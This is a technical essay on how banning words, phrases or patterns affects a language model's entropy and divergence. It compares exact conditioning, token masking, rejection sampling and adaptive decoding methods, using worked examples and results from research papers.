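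Suppose the shortest way to state a quiz answer takes three tokens, and the number of wordings grows by a factor of 1,000 with each further token. Forbidding the three-token wording reduces entropy by about 10^-15 nats per token. Forbidding the four-token wordings adds 10^-17 to the loss, the five-token wordings 10^-19, and so on. Forbidding the whole meaning therefore loses only 1% more entropy than forbidding its shortest wording. If the number of wordings grew by a factor of 50,000 per token, the loss would be about twice that from the shortest wording alone, and at 99,000 about a hundred times. At 100,000 the sum is infinite and the method fails.

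Below that threshold, then, what matters most is how briefly one can say the forbidden thing.

These figures compare paraphrases with random strings of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. Paraphrases make up a larger share of readable texts, because λ is much smaller while the number of paraphrases, which are all readable, stays the same. If readable text has 12 possible continuations per token and a given meaning has 3, ten-token paraphrases of that meaning make up about one in a million readable sequences of that length. The condition still holds, and the loss still shrinks as the paraphrases get longer, but only by a factor of four per token.

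Broad meanings may not meet the condition. If half of the passages of every length are cheerful, the number of cheerful passages grows as fast as the number of all passages, so κ equals λ. Forbidding cheerful responses reduces entropy by 1 bit per response if all responses are equally likely. Forbidding cheerful passages anywhere in a text could remove anything from very little of the capacity to all of it, depending on how the passages overlap.

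This can be made more exact for binary sequences. If two sequences count as paraphrases when they differ in at most a tenth of their digits, the number of paraphrases of a sequence of length $n$ grows roughly like 1.38^n. If they may differ in up to half of their digits, it grows like 2^n, as fast as the number of all sequences. Rosenfeld and Shen's game works for any share below half. For any ε above zero, there is an endless binary sequence in which any two neighbouring blocks of equal length, beyond some minimum length, differ in at least a share ½ − ε of their digits. A writer can therefore avoid following any long passage with a close variant of it.

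Rosenfeld also considers a ban that no program could enforce. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a sequence, which no general procedure can compute. For a number $d$ below 1, the ban covers every binary sequence of length $n$ with complexity at most $dn - C$, where the constant $C$ spares short sequences. The number of forbidden sequences grows like $2^{dn}$, which is slower than $2^n$, and a large enough $C$ keeps the capacity as close to 1 bit as one likes.

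### Limiting a phrase instead of forbidding it

Elishco and colleagues use the term "semiconstrained system" for a rule that limits how often a pattern may occur, as when a newspaper editor accepts "at the end of the day" now and then but not in every article. A sequence is allowed if the pattern occurs in at most a fraction $p$ of the possible places, so $p = 0$ bans the pattern and $p = 1$ imposes no restriction. One of their examples is flash memory, where neighbouring cells interfere most when their charges are at the highest, lowest and highest level in turn. Making this pattern rarer reduces errors, but banning it entirely may reduce capacity more than necessary.

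A limit on how often a pattern may occur causes no loss if it is at or above the pattern's frequency in random text. For 11 in binary sequences, that frequency is 25%. Under a lower limit, the capacity is the highest entropy rate of any source that satisfies it. *Encoding Semiconstrained Systems* (Elishco, Meyerovitch and Schwartz, 2016) gives a general formula for this capacity. If 11 may occur in at most 10% of positions, the best source emits a 1 with probability 0.43 after a 0 and 0.27 after a 1. Its entropy rate is 0.932 bits per symbol.

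| Limit on 11 | Capacity (bits) | Capacity loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.932 | 0.068 |
| 5% | 0.860 | 0.140 |
| 0% (full ban) | 0.694 | 0.306 |

Going from 5% to zero loses more entropy than going from 25% to 5%. The same is true of rare phrases. If a long phrase cannot overlap itself and its frequency is limited to a fraction $c$ of what it would be in random text, the entropy loss is about $1 - c + c \ln c$ times that of a full ban. Halving the phrase's frequency therefore loses only about 15% as much entropy as eliminating it. This is encouraging for soft bans, such as settings that make a token less likely without blocking it.

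A soft ban also differs from a list of forbidden patterns because its limit applies to the text as a whole. One paragraph can far exceed the limit, and a long enough text can contain a hundred 1s in a row. Elishco and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every non-empty list of forbidden patterns rules out some text that a soft ban allows. Stricter rules can still come arbitrarily close to the soft ban's capacity, for example by allowing only texts built from long chunks that each stay slightly below the limit.

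### Never repeat an n-gram

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, and some text-generation software has a setting that prevents a model from using any n-gram twice. This rule has no lasting capacity at all. There are only $q^n$ different n-grams, so an allowed text can have at most $q^n + n - 1$ tokens. Beyond that length $N$ is zero, and so is the rate at which information can continue to flow. (Under the strict definition, Elishco and colleagues assign a capacity of minus infinity to any rule that allows only finitely many texts.)

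Texts can reach the maximum length. For example, the binary sequence 00110 contains each of 00, 01, 11 and 10 exactly once. Sequences like this come from de Bruijn sequences, which exist for every alphabet and every $n$. *Partitioning de Bruijn Graphs into Fixed-Length Cycles for Robot Identification and Tracking* (2015) describes a way to construct them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $n = 3$, the longest allowed text has about 10^15 tokens.

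Forbidding any three-token sequence from repeating removes almost no entropy from random text of ordinary length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs of places where a sequence could repeat, and each pair matches with probability 10^-15, so the total loss is less than a billionth of a bit. Even at the maximum length, beyond which every text must contain a repeat, there are $(q!)^{q^{n-1}}$ allowed texts, where q is the vocabulary size and n is the sequence length. That is about 15.2 bits per token, compared with 16.6 without the rule.

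The problem arises because the rule forbids repeats at any distance. Repeats can be kept far apart in an endless text. Rosenfeld and Shen prove that for any $c$ below 2, there is an endless binary sequence in which, for all sufficiently large $n$, two copies of the same string of length $n$ start at least $c^n$ places apart. For $c$ above 2 this is impossible because there aren't enough different strings. With the 100,000-token vocabulary, a rule against repeating any three-token sequence from the last million tokens would allow endless texts and reduce the entropy by only about a billionth of a nat per token.

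## How much entropy does a particular model lose under a ban?

Böcherer and colleagues proved that a language model that obeys a ban cannot have an entropy rate above the remaining capacity. This limit is very high, starting at 16.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. To lower it to the equivalent of a branching factor of 12, the highest that Yang and colleagues measured, a ban would have to leave only 12 tokens available at each step, forbidding about 99.99% of all continuations.

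The same bound also gives a minimum for the entropy loss. A model with a branching factor of 12 leaves 13 bits of capacity per token unused, so its entropy loss is at least the capacity loss minus 13 bits. This minimum is above zero only for bans that remove more than 13 bits of capacity per token, and realistic blocklists remove far less.

### Two words out of 100,000

The capacity loss does not limit how much entropy a particular model can lose. Suppose a model picks evenly between "heads" and "tails" at every step and never uses the other 99,998 tokens in its vocabulary. Its entropy rate is 1 bit per token. If we forbid "tails", it can only repeat "heads", so it loses the whole bit. The capacity falls from log₂ 100,000 to log₂ 99,999, or by 0.000014 bits, so the entropy loss is about 70,000 times the capacity loss.

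Now forbid the 99,998 unused tokens instead. This removes 15.6 bits of capacity, and the model carries on exactly as before.

The capacity loss is still an unreliable estimate for real language models, even though they give nearly every token some probability. If the unused tokens had a total probability of one in a billion, the figures would barely change.

### The smallest change that obeys a ban

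Let $P$ be the model's distribution over complete outputs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of the forbidden set $B$. Exact conditioning gives every allowed output the new probability $P^*(x) = P(x)/(1-\varepsilon)$. Any other distribution $Q$ that obeys the ban satisfies

$$D(Q \parallel P) = D(Q \parallel P^*) + \log_2 \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

This follows because $P(x) = (1-\varepsilon)P^*(x)$ for every allowed output $x$. Replacing $P^*$ with $P$ therefore adds $-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ to every logarithm in the divergence, and so to their average. The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q = P^*$. The smallest possible divergence from $P$ is therefore $-\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ bits, which only exact conditioning achieves.

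The information theorist Imre Csiszár studied such closest distributions, which he called I-projections. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) give this proof for language models and take the conditioned distribution as the ideal that practical methods should approximate. They point out that a model could easily obey a ban by always writing the same allowed sentence, so the difficulty lies in obeying it while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

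The minimum divergence depends only on ε, the probability of the forbidden set. It is 0.014 bits if the model would have broken the rule 1% of the time, 1 bit if half of the time, and about 10 bits if 99.9% of the time. *The concentration game* (2026) calls this quantity the event cost. A program that discards forbidden texts and draws again needs 1/(1 − ε) drafts on average, so each extra bit of divergence doubles the number of drafts. Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step separately, but these changes can add up to more than the minimum for the whole text. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) calls their sum a projection tax.

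### When a ban raises entropy

The entropy loss under exact conditioning also depends on how varied the forbidden outputs are. Let $H$ be the model's entropy before the ban and $H^*$ its entropy afterwards. Let $H_B$ be the entropy of an output given that it is forbidden.

We can describe a random output in two stages, first whether it is forbidden and then which output it is. By the chain rule,

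$$H = h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon H_B + (1-\varepsilon) H^*$$

Here $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ is the binary entropy, the information in a yes-or-no answer when "yes" has probability $\varepsilon$. Solving for $H^*$ and subtracting it from $H$ gives the entropy loss:

$$H - H^* = \frac{h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,(H_B - H)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

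Suppose a program tells one joke half the time and otherwise picks one of 1,024 others at random. Its entropy is 6 bits. If we forbid the most frequent joke, $H_B$ is zero and the formula gives a loss of −4 bits, so entropy rises to 10 bits. If we instead forbid the other 1,024 jokes, $H_B$ is 10 bits and the program loses all 6 bits of its entropy. The divergence is exactly 1 bit in both cases.

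In general, a ban raises entropy when

$$H_B < H - \frac{h(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

A ban raises entropy only if the forbidden outputs are much less varied than the model's output as a whole. When the ban covers a single output, $H_B$ is zero. If that output is also fairly rare, banning it raises entropy when its probability is more than about 2.7 times $2^{-H}$, the probability of each output in a uniform distribution with the same entropy as the model.

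Stock replies easily pass this test. Suppose the shop's customer-service program sends "I don't know." as the entire reply 5% of the time, and its replies have 30 bits of entropy. Forbidding the stock reply raises the entropy by about 1.3 bits, which multiplies the effective number of replies by 2.4. Longer replies make such a rise even more likely because they have more total entropy. Even at a branching factor of 1.2, a 200-token answer has more than 50 bits, so almost any reply that a model visibly overuses is far above the threshold.

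The ban removes one of the replies the shop's program can send and adds none. Customers will still see more variety, because the program now sends its other replies more often, but this doesn't mean the ban has made the program more creative.

The formula also limits the loss from bans on rare outputs. A text of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $q$ can have at most $N \log_2 q$ bits of entropy, so the loss is at most

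$$\frac{h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon N \log_2 q}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For 200 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a forbidden set with a probability of one in a million, this comes to about 0.003 bits for the entire text. Unlike the capacity loss, this figure is an upper bound on the entropy that exact conditioning can remove. Calculating it requires only the text length, the vocabulary size and an estimate of how often the model would break the rule.

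### Survival over long texts

Under a pattern ban, longer texts are more likely to break the rule. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) considers a model that has the same chance $p$ of making a forbidden move at every token. Its chance of writing $d$ tokens without one is $(1-p)^d$. If $p$ is 1%, about 13% of 200-token texts obey the rule, but only about one in 23,000 texts of 1,000 tokens does.

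In real text, the probability of a word depends on what came before it. For example, "goblin" is more likely after "small" than after "quarterly". The simplest model with this property is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current state, such as the last symbol or the last few. We can write these probabilities as a matrix $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$.

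We apply a pattern ban by setting to zero every entry of $W$ that would complete a forbidden pattern. We did the same to a matrix of 0s and 1s to find the capacity earlier. Each row of $W$ originally sums to 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 1. The ban lowers this eigenvalue to $\rho < 1$. *On Escape rate for subshift with Markov measure* (Agarwal, Cheriyath and Tikekar, 2024) proves that the probability of generating $n$ symbols without a forbidden pattern shrinks like $\rho^n$, for any finite list of patterns and any Markov chain in which every state can be reached from every other.

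Each further token multiplies the probability that the text has obeyed the rule so far by about $\rho$, so we can call $\rho$ the survival rate. The divergence of the exactly conditioned model from the original is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it grows by about $-\log_2 \rho$ bits per token.

Csiszar, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, worked out what the conditioned text looks like. If the remaining transitions still connect all the states, the middle of a long text behaves like a new Markov chain with the probabilities

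$$W^*_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{r_j}{\rho\, r_i}$$

for the transitions that are still allowed. The vector $r$ is the one that the reduced matrix stretches by $\rho$, and $r_i$ measures how good the prospects of obeying the rule are from state $i$. The formula is the one for the Parry measure with the model's own probabilities in place of the 1s. Instead of symbols that leave more continuations open, the conditioned chain favours symbols after which the original model would be less likely to break the rule.

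The claim is limited to the middle of a text because conditioning works differently near the end. Few tokens remain there in which to break the rule, so a state that would probably lead to a violation in the long run is less of a problem.

The entropy loss per token follows from the divergence cost and one other average. An output that had probability $P(x)$ now has probability $P(x)/(1-\varepsilon)$, so it carries less information than before by exactly the divergence cost. Therefore

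$$\text{entropy loss} = \text{divergence cost} - \text{rise in average surprise}$$

The surprise of a text is its information $\log_2(1/P(x))$ under the original model, and the rise is the average surprise of texts written under the ban minus the average before it. If the ban removes clichés, the remaining texts are more surprising on average, so the entropy loss is smaller than the divergence cost and may be negative. Removing unusual texts lowers the average surprise, which makes the entropy loss larger than the divergence cost.

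### Forbidding "11" at three different frequencies

The simplest test is again a binary source that may not produce two 1s in a row. Suppose the original source chooses every symbol independently and produces a 1 with probability $p$. After the deletion, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-p & p \\ 1-p & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its largest eigenvalue is

$$\rho = \frac{(1-p) + \sqrt{(1-p)(1+3p)}}{2}$$

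Agarwal and colleagues give a more general version of this formula for sources in which each symbol depends on the one before. For three values of $p$, exact conditioning has these effects, in bits per symbol:

| Probability of a 1 | Entropy before | Entropy after | Entropy loss | Divergence cost | Capacity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.405 | 0.064 | 0.013 | 0.306 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.694 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
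| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.500 | −0.031 | 1.498 | 0.306 |

The capacity loss is the same in every row because the rule is the same.

With $p = 0.1$, the source seldom produces two 1s in a row. About 40% of its 100-symbol sequences contain no such pair, so the divergence is small. The entropy loss is almost five times as large because the ban reduces the share of 1s from 10% to 8.4%. The rare 1s carry much of the information, so sequences with fewer of them are more predictable.

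All three measures agree at $p = 0.5$ because a fair coin uses all of the available capacity. Every sequence of a given length is equally surprising, so the average surprise cannot change.

The source with $p = 0.9$ mostly produces long runs of 1s, which the ban makes impossible. A 100-symbol sequence from this source obeys the ban with a probability of only about $2^{-149}$. The ban reduces the share of 1s from 90% to 41.8% and makes the output slightly less predictable. Entropy rises for any $p$ above about 0.88. The divergence is more than three times the source's original entropy, so the change in entropy alone doesn't show how much harm the ban does. The new entropy rate is still below the remaining capacity of 0.694 bits, as it must be.

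A ban can also remove all of a source's entropy rate at a small divergence cost. If $p$ stays at 0.9 and the ban is on 10 instead of 11, the source can never produce another 0 after its first 1, so its entropy rate falls from 0.469 bits to zero. The survival rate is 0.9 and the divergence cost is only 0.152 bits per symbol, a tenth of its value when 11 is forbidden. The divergence cost is small because the source already produces long runs of 1s and needs to change fairly little to produce only 1s.

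These cases are the reason to report the entropy loss and the divergence cost together. Either can be small while the other is large.

### Capacity as a special case of pressure

Capacity loss and divergence cost have the same mathematical form. Give every allowed sequence of $n$ symbols a weight, add up the weights, and call the total $Z_n$. The limit

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\log_2 Z_n}{n}$$

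is the topological pressure, a term that mathematicians took from thermodynamics.

If every sequence has weight 1, $Z_n$ is the number of allowed sequences and the pressure is the capacity. If the weight is the model's probability, $Z_n$ is the probability that the model's output satisfies the ban. Without a ban this probability is 1, so the pressure is zero. A ban makes it shrink like $\rho^n$, so the pressure becomes $\log_2 \rho$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the exponential rate at which a Markov chain runs into forbidden patterns always equals the drop in pressure, with the chain's own probabilities as weights. This rate is the divergence cost per token. It equals the capacity loss if the chain is the Parry measure, because the Parry measure gives all long sequences almost the same weight.

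So Shannon's way of counting also applies to language models, provided that we weight each text by how likely the model is to write it.

Pressure also has a second definition, as the highest value that any source obeying the rule can reach for

$$\text{entropy rate} + \text{average log-probability per token under the original model}$$

In *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, Kempton and Burrell (2025) apply this description to language models. They use entropy as a proxy for a text's diversity and log-probability as a proxy for its quality, though they acknowledge that both are imperfect. Exact conditioning maximizes the sum of entropy and log-probability over the allowed texts.

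For the source with $p = 0.9$, exact conditioning gives an entropy rate of 0.500 bits and an average log-probability of −1.998 under the original source. The divergence from the original source is the negative of their sum, 1.498 bits per symbol. The Parry measure obeys the same ban with more entropy, 0.694 bits, but its sequences are much less likely under the original source. Their average log-probability is −2.446, so the divergence is 1.752 bits per symbol. The difference would be much larger for a language model, because the highest-entropy source with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces gibberish.

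### What a rare phrase costs

For a rare phrase, we can estimate the divergence from a probability, without finding the eigenvalue of a large matrix. *Escape rates for Gibbs measures* (2010) contains a theorem about patterns that become longer and rarer. In the limit, the divergence in nats per token equals the probability that the pattern starts at a given place. If the pattern consists of one piece repeated, this value is multiplied by one minus the probability that the source continues with another repetition.

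The approximation is already good for 11 with $p = 0.1$. The pattern has probability 0.01 at any given place, and the symbol after it is another 1 with probability 0.1, so the estimated cost is 0.01 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.009 nats, or 0.0130 bits. The exact value is 0.0133 bits.

If a model trained on newspaper copy writes "at the end of the day" once every 100,000 tokens, forbidding the phrase has a divergence cost of about 10^-5 nats per token. The capacity loss, counting each of the six words as one token, is about 10^-30 nats. The divergence cost is 10^25 times larger because the model writes the phrase that much more often than a source of random tokens would. Over a 500-token article, the divergence cost is only 0.007 bits, but it can add up over a long text or a long blocklist, where the capacity loss would remain negligible.

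A model loses less entropy when a repetitive phrase is forbidden than the phrase's frequency implies. Suppose a model writes song lyrics, and after "la la la" it adds another "la" 80% of the time. Copies of "la la la" then come in clusters of five on average, compared with two for the ten 1s in random text. Forbidding "la la la" therefore removes about a fifth as much entropy as forbidding an equally frequent phrase that doesn't repeat.

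### Avoiding a word by changing the language

Banning a very common word can also reduce a model's entropy only slightly, if the model can switch to text that doesn't use the word. For example, a model might write English and French equally often and switch between them with a probability of 0.1% at each token. The word "the" makes up 5% of its English tokens and never appears in its French.

A model that wrote only English, choosing each token independently, would lose 0.074 bits of entropy per token if "the" were forbidden. The bilingual model loses only 0.0014 bits per token because it often writes hundreds of tokens of French in a row, and these passages already satisfy the ban. Conditioning exactly on the ban over a very long text therefore produces almost entirely French. Only about 0.04% of the tokens in the middle of the text are English, according to the formula of Csiszar and colleagues.

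Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound that covers such cases. If the chain's matrix has a positive eigenvalue other than 1, and $\theta$ is the largest of these, then forbidding any single pattern lowers the entropy by at most $-\log_2 \theta$ bits per symbol. In the bilingual model $\theta$ is 0.998, so banning a single word or phrase, however common, lowers the entropy by at most 0.003 bits per token. A large $\theta$ means that the source moves slowly between different kinds of text, so under the ban it can stay in a kind where the pattern doesn't occur.

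I wouldn't take the low divergence as evidence that word bans work well, because a reader who wanted English would regard the result as a complete failure. The divergence is an average over everything the model might have written, and it is low whenever the new texts were reasonably likely to begin with. A prompt that asks for English makes the original model much less likely to write French, so switching to French increases the divergence more than it would without the prompt.

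### Models with a long memory

A language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain whose state is the text in the window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) develops this description and shows that such a chain has a long-run distribution over its states, though models with larger windows need more steps to approach it. The result of Csiszar and colleagues extends to sources that depend on several previous symbols if we treat each block of symbols as one state. So in principle, every language model with a limited context window has a survival rate under any pattern ban.

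Kempton and Burrell remark that the pressure could in theory be found as the largest eigenvalue of "a very large matrix". But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 10^5000 states, so nobody can calculate the entropy loss from the matrix.

Kim and colleagues explain that exact conditioning would be feasible if the model were replaced by a chain with a short memory. For a model that uses only the last few tokens, a program can work through all the states and calculate how likely each is to lead to a forbidden word. They know of no comparable technique for neural networks. In their example, where the word "malaria" is banned, a conditioned model must already be less likely to write that a proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of something, because "malaria" is likely to come next. A chain that remembers three tokens would retain only "the risk of" and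 lose the mention of mosquitoes.

English has connections much longer than that. Shannon thought that the entropy per character, given the text before it, stops falling at around 100 characters of context. Scheibner (2025) repeated the measurement with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* and found that in many kinds of text it continues to fall up to at least 10,000 characters. A short-memory chain will therefore overestimate the entropy of the text and give the wrong entropy loss for a ban on words that depend on a distant topic. I expect the error to be much smaller for a fixed phrase such as "at the end of the day", which depends mostly on the words right next to it.

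A compromise is to train a simpler model to imitate the large one. Melcer and colleagues describe a method that uses a hidden Markov model, a chain whose states are unobserved conditions that make some tokens more likely than others. It has thousands or tens of thousands of states, few enough that we can calculate the probability that a text will later break the rule. They report that the approximation tends to become inaccurate when almost every continuation soon leads to an error.

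The theory doesn't require a finite memory. *Escape rates for Gibbs measures* covers sources that depend on their entire past, as long as the influence of distant symbols fades exponentially. Scheibner's measurements give some reason to doubt that written English meets this condition in a useful way, because if that influence takes thousands of characters to fade, the limiting formulas would be accurate only for extremely long texts.

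### Estimating the losses from samples

For texts of a fixed length, though, the formulas for complete outputs hold for any model, however long its memory. A developer can apply them using only samples and the probabilities that the model gave them. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 texts of 200 tokens from a model and finds that 9,400 avoid the forbidden phrase. The divergence cost of exact conditioning is then about $-\log_2 0.94$, or 0.089 bits for the whole text.

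To estimate the entropy loss, the developer also adds up the information in each text's tokens. If the average is 300 bits for all 10,000 texts and 301 bits for the 9,400 allowed ones, the entropy after the ban is 301 − 0.089, or about 300.9 bits, so the ban has raised it by about 0.9 bits. A difference this small could easily be noise if the texts vary a lot, and the developer might need many more samples to be sure of its sign.

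Sampling fails when nearly every text breaks the rule. If none of the 10,000 texts is allowed, the developer can be fairly confident that the divergence cost is above 11.7 bits but cannot tell whether it is 12 or 1,000. Kempton and Burrell had a related difficulty with Llama 2-7B, a language model from Meta. They wanted to compare exact conditioning with the usual step-by-step method for a rule that allows only the most likely tokens at each position, but this took so much computation that they used texts of 15 tokens.

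## Does the way a ban is enforced change its cost?

Exact conditioning enforces a ban with the smallest possible change to the model's output, but most software uses masking instead. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's programming interface and the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar among the systems that use masking. Masking is popular because it never discards a draft. It removes a token only when that token would break the rule, after the model has already written everything leading up to it.

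### Three tokens and 27 strings

Melcer and colleagues tested masking on a toy model that writes three tokens, each of them A, B or C with equal probability, so all 27 strings are equally likely. If a rule forbids AAA, exact conditioning gives each of the other 26 strings a probability of 1/26. With a mask, the model still starts with AA one time in nine, but only B or C can follow. AAB and AAC therefore each have a probability of 1/18, while the other 24 strings stay at 1/27.

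As shown earlier, when a method obeys a ban, its output's divergence from the original model $P$ is the sum of two parts. The first, $-\log_2 P(\text{allowed})$, is unavoidable. The second is the output's divergence from $P^*$, the exactly conditioned distribution. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang et al., 2024) uses the same identity to compare methods.

Forbidding AAA causes a divergence of at least ln(27/26), or 0.038 nats, from the original distribution. Exact conditioning achieves this minimum. Masking adds 0.007 nats, an increase of about a fifth, for a total of 0.045. Under both methods, the entropy loss equals the divergence because all the original strings were equally likely.

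Melcer and colleagues also drew 10,000 strings under each of several rules and measured how far the results were from exact conditioning. Even with no rule, they measured a gap of 0.0014 nats, because a finite sample never matches a distribution perfectly.

| Forbidden strings | Unavoidable cost (nats) | Added by masking, measured (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.038 | 0.0075 |
| AAA and ACC | 0.077 | 0.014 |
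| AAA and AAC | 0.077 | 0.043 |
| All that begin with A, except AAC | 0.351 | 0.384 |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 1.910 | 0.177 |
| All except AAA and BAA | 2.603 | 0.000 |

Forbidding AAA and AAC has a higher divergence cost than forbidding AAA and ACC because both forbidden strings begin with AA, and the mask moves all of their probability to AAB. When AAC is the only allowed string that begins with A, the masked model still begins with A a third of the time, so AAC gets a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/19. Masking more than doubles the divergence cost here. It adds nothing when only AAA and BAA remain, although that rule forbids 25 of the 27 strings, because A and B are equally likely to lead to an allowed string. The added cost depends on how unevenly the forbidden probability is spread over the possible beginnings.

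### What the mask ignores

Park and colleagues write the exact rule for choosing the next token as

$$P^*(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}) \propto P(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}) \; c(y_1 \dots y_t)$$

where $c$ is the probability that the original model, continuing from this point, would finish with an allowed text. It does the same job as the vector $r$ in the formula for Markov chains. A mask in effect replaces $c$ with 1 wherever an allowed ending exists, however unlikely that ending is. Calculating the true value would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and a neural network offers no shortcut for the sum.

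*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through a rule that allows 17 five-digit binary strings, namely 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. If the original model gives them equal probability, each should get 1/17. But if a masked model begins with 0 half the time, it can then only produce 00000, so that string gets a probability of 1/2. Park and colleagues tried the rule on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. The model did this about 90% of the time without the rule but only 30% with masking, although the unrestricted model would hardly ever have answered 00000.

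Masking distorts the output distribution most when the forbidden token was almost certain. Suppose half of a model's two-token outputs begin with A, and the next token is A 99.99% of the time and B otherwise. Melcer and colleagues point out that if the rule forbids AA, masking gives AB a probability of one half. Exact conditioning gives it about 0.0001. The resulting divergence from the original model is 1 bit with exact conditioning and 6.6 bits with masking. The same problem can arise with familiar phrases. After "at the end of the", a model trained on newspaper copy probably gives "day" a high probability, and masking that word leaves only words the model rated as unlikely.

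### Masking can leave more entropy or less

Masking can never have a lower divergence cost than exact conditioning, but its effect on entropy can go either way. Take again the binary source that writes a 1 with probability $p$ and may not write two in a row. A mask forces a 0 after every 1 and changes nothing else. In bits per symbol:

| Probability of a 1 | Entropy loss, exact | Entropy loss, masking | Divergence cost, exact | Divergence cost, masking |
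|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.0133 | 0.0138 |
| 0.5 | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | −0.031 | 0.222 | 1.498 | 1.574 |

With $p = 0.9$, the masked source still produces a 1 after 90% of its 0s, so its output mostly alternates between the two digits. Exact conditioning lowers that share to 72%, because every 1 must be followed by a 0, which the original source rarely produces. The output is therefore less regular, and entropy rises slightly above that of the original source, whereas masking removes almost half of it.

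With $p = 0.1$ the order reverses, and masking loses less entropy. The masked source keeps more of its rare 1s, which carry much of the information. They make up 9.1% of all symbols, compared with 8.4% with the other method. Masking still has the higher divergence cost, so entropy alone would give the false impression that it changes the source less.

### Throwing drafts away

Rejection sampling redraws the whole text until one passes, which samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on the ban. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no number of drafts guarantees an allowed text. If each token has a 1% chance of violating the ban, getting an allowed 1,000-token text takes about 23,000 drafts on average.

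Some of that work is wasted because the program may write and discard the same bad text many times. Park and colleagues designed a method called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) that uses past samples to estimate $c$:

1. Assume that $c$ is 1 for every beginning that still has an allowed ending.
2. Draw a text with these estimates. The first one is an ordinary masked sample.
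3. Go back through the text from its end and lower the estimate at each step by the probability of the tokens that the mask removed there.
4. Draw the next text with the new estimates.

In the binary example, if the first sample is 00000, the estimate for beginning with 0 drops from 1 to about 4 in 10 billion, and later samples almost never begin that way. The estimates approach the true values as samples accumulate, but the early samples are biased and convergence can be very slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks with the model Mistral-7B. On one programming task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363.

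Melcer and colleagues use the name ASAp for a variant that uses no mask and is exact from the first sample. When a draft breaks the rule, the program subtracts that draft's probability from the model and restarts from the first token, repeating this until a draft passes. Subtracting forbidden texts never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two allowed texts, so the output has the right distribution. The method took 1.02 model calls per output token when AAA was the only forbidden string, and 3.64 when only four of the 27 strings were allowed. In long texts with many possible violations, the program has to discover each one separately and is hardly faster than plain rejection sampling.

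Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, rule out more invalid outputs with each draft. At every position, their program finds all the tokens that would break the rule and subtracts their probability, whether or not the model chose them. In their example, which uses simple sums such as 1+0+1, a single failed draft removes 63% of the model's probability, compared with 9% when only the failed text is subtracted. The method remains exact. It produced 100 valid XML files from 440 drafts, while plain rejection sampling did not reach 100 in 2,000.

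Llama-3.1-8B also translated 1,034 questions into database queries. The exact methods gave the right result for 57% to 58% of the questions, and masking did for 52.5%. The new method needed 1.11 drafts per query, compared with 2.06 for rejection sampling, so it avoided masking's bias with about 11% more drafts than masking uses.

Phrase bans are harder to handle in long texts. Parys and colleagues report that their method works poorly when the forbidden texts don't share beginnings, because each failure then removes very little probability. A model can produce "at the end of the day" after many different openings, and ruling out one opening leaves the others possible.

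### Going back part of the way

Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise, approximately aligned decoding, that usually keeps most of a failed draft. The program generates text until a token completes a forbidden sequence, then subtracts the probability of that text from the model. Starting from the beginning of the draft, it compares each token's new probability with its old one. If the probability has fallen, the program keeps the token with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old; otherwise it always keeps the token. At the first token it rejects, the program draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen and continues from there.

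Suppose the toy model has just written AAA. The program keeps the first A with probability 92%. If it keeps the first, it keeps the second with probability 75%, and it never keeps the third. It replaces only the last token in 69% of cases, goes back to the second token in 23%, and goes back to the first in 8%. A mask would always replace only the last token, and ASAp would always start again.

The method spreads the forbidden probability more widely than a mask does, but still unevenly, because it makes the comparison only after a violation. When AAC is the only allowed string that begins with A, its output diverges from exact conditioning by 0.154 nats, compared with 0.384 for masking. It uses 1.21 model calls per token, compared with 1.11 for masking and 1.23 for ASAp. It needs only slightly fewer calls than ASAp for such short strings, but far fewer for long texts.

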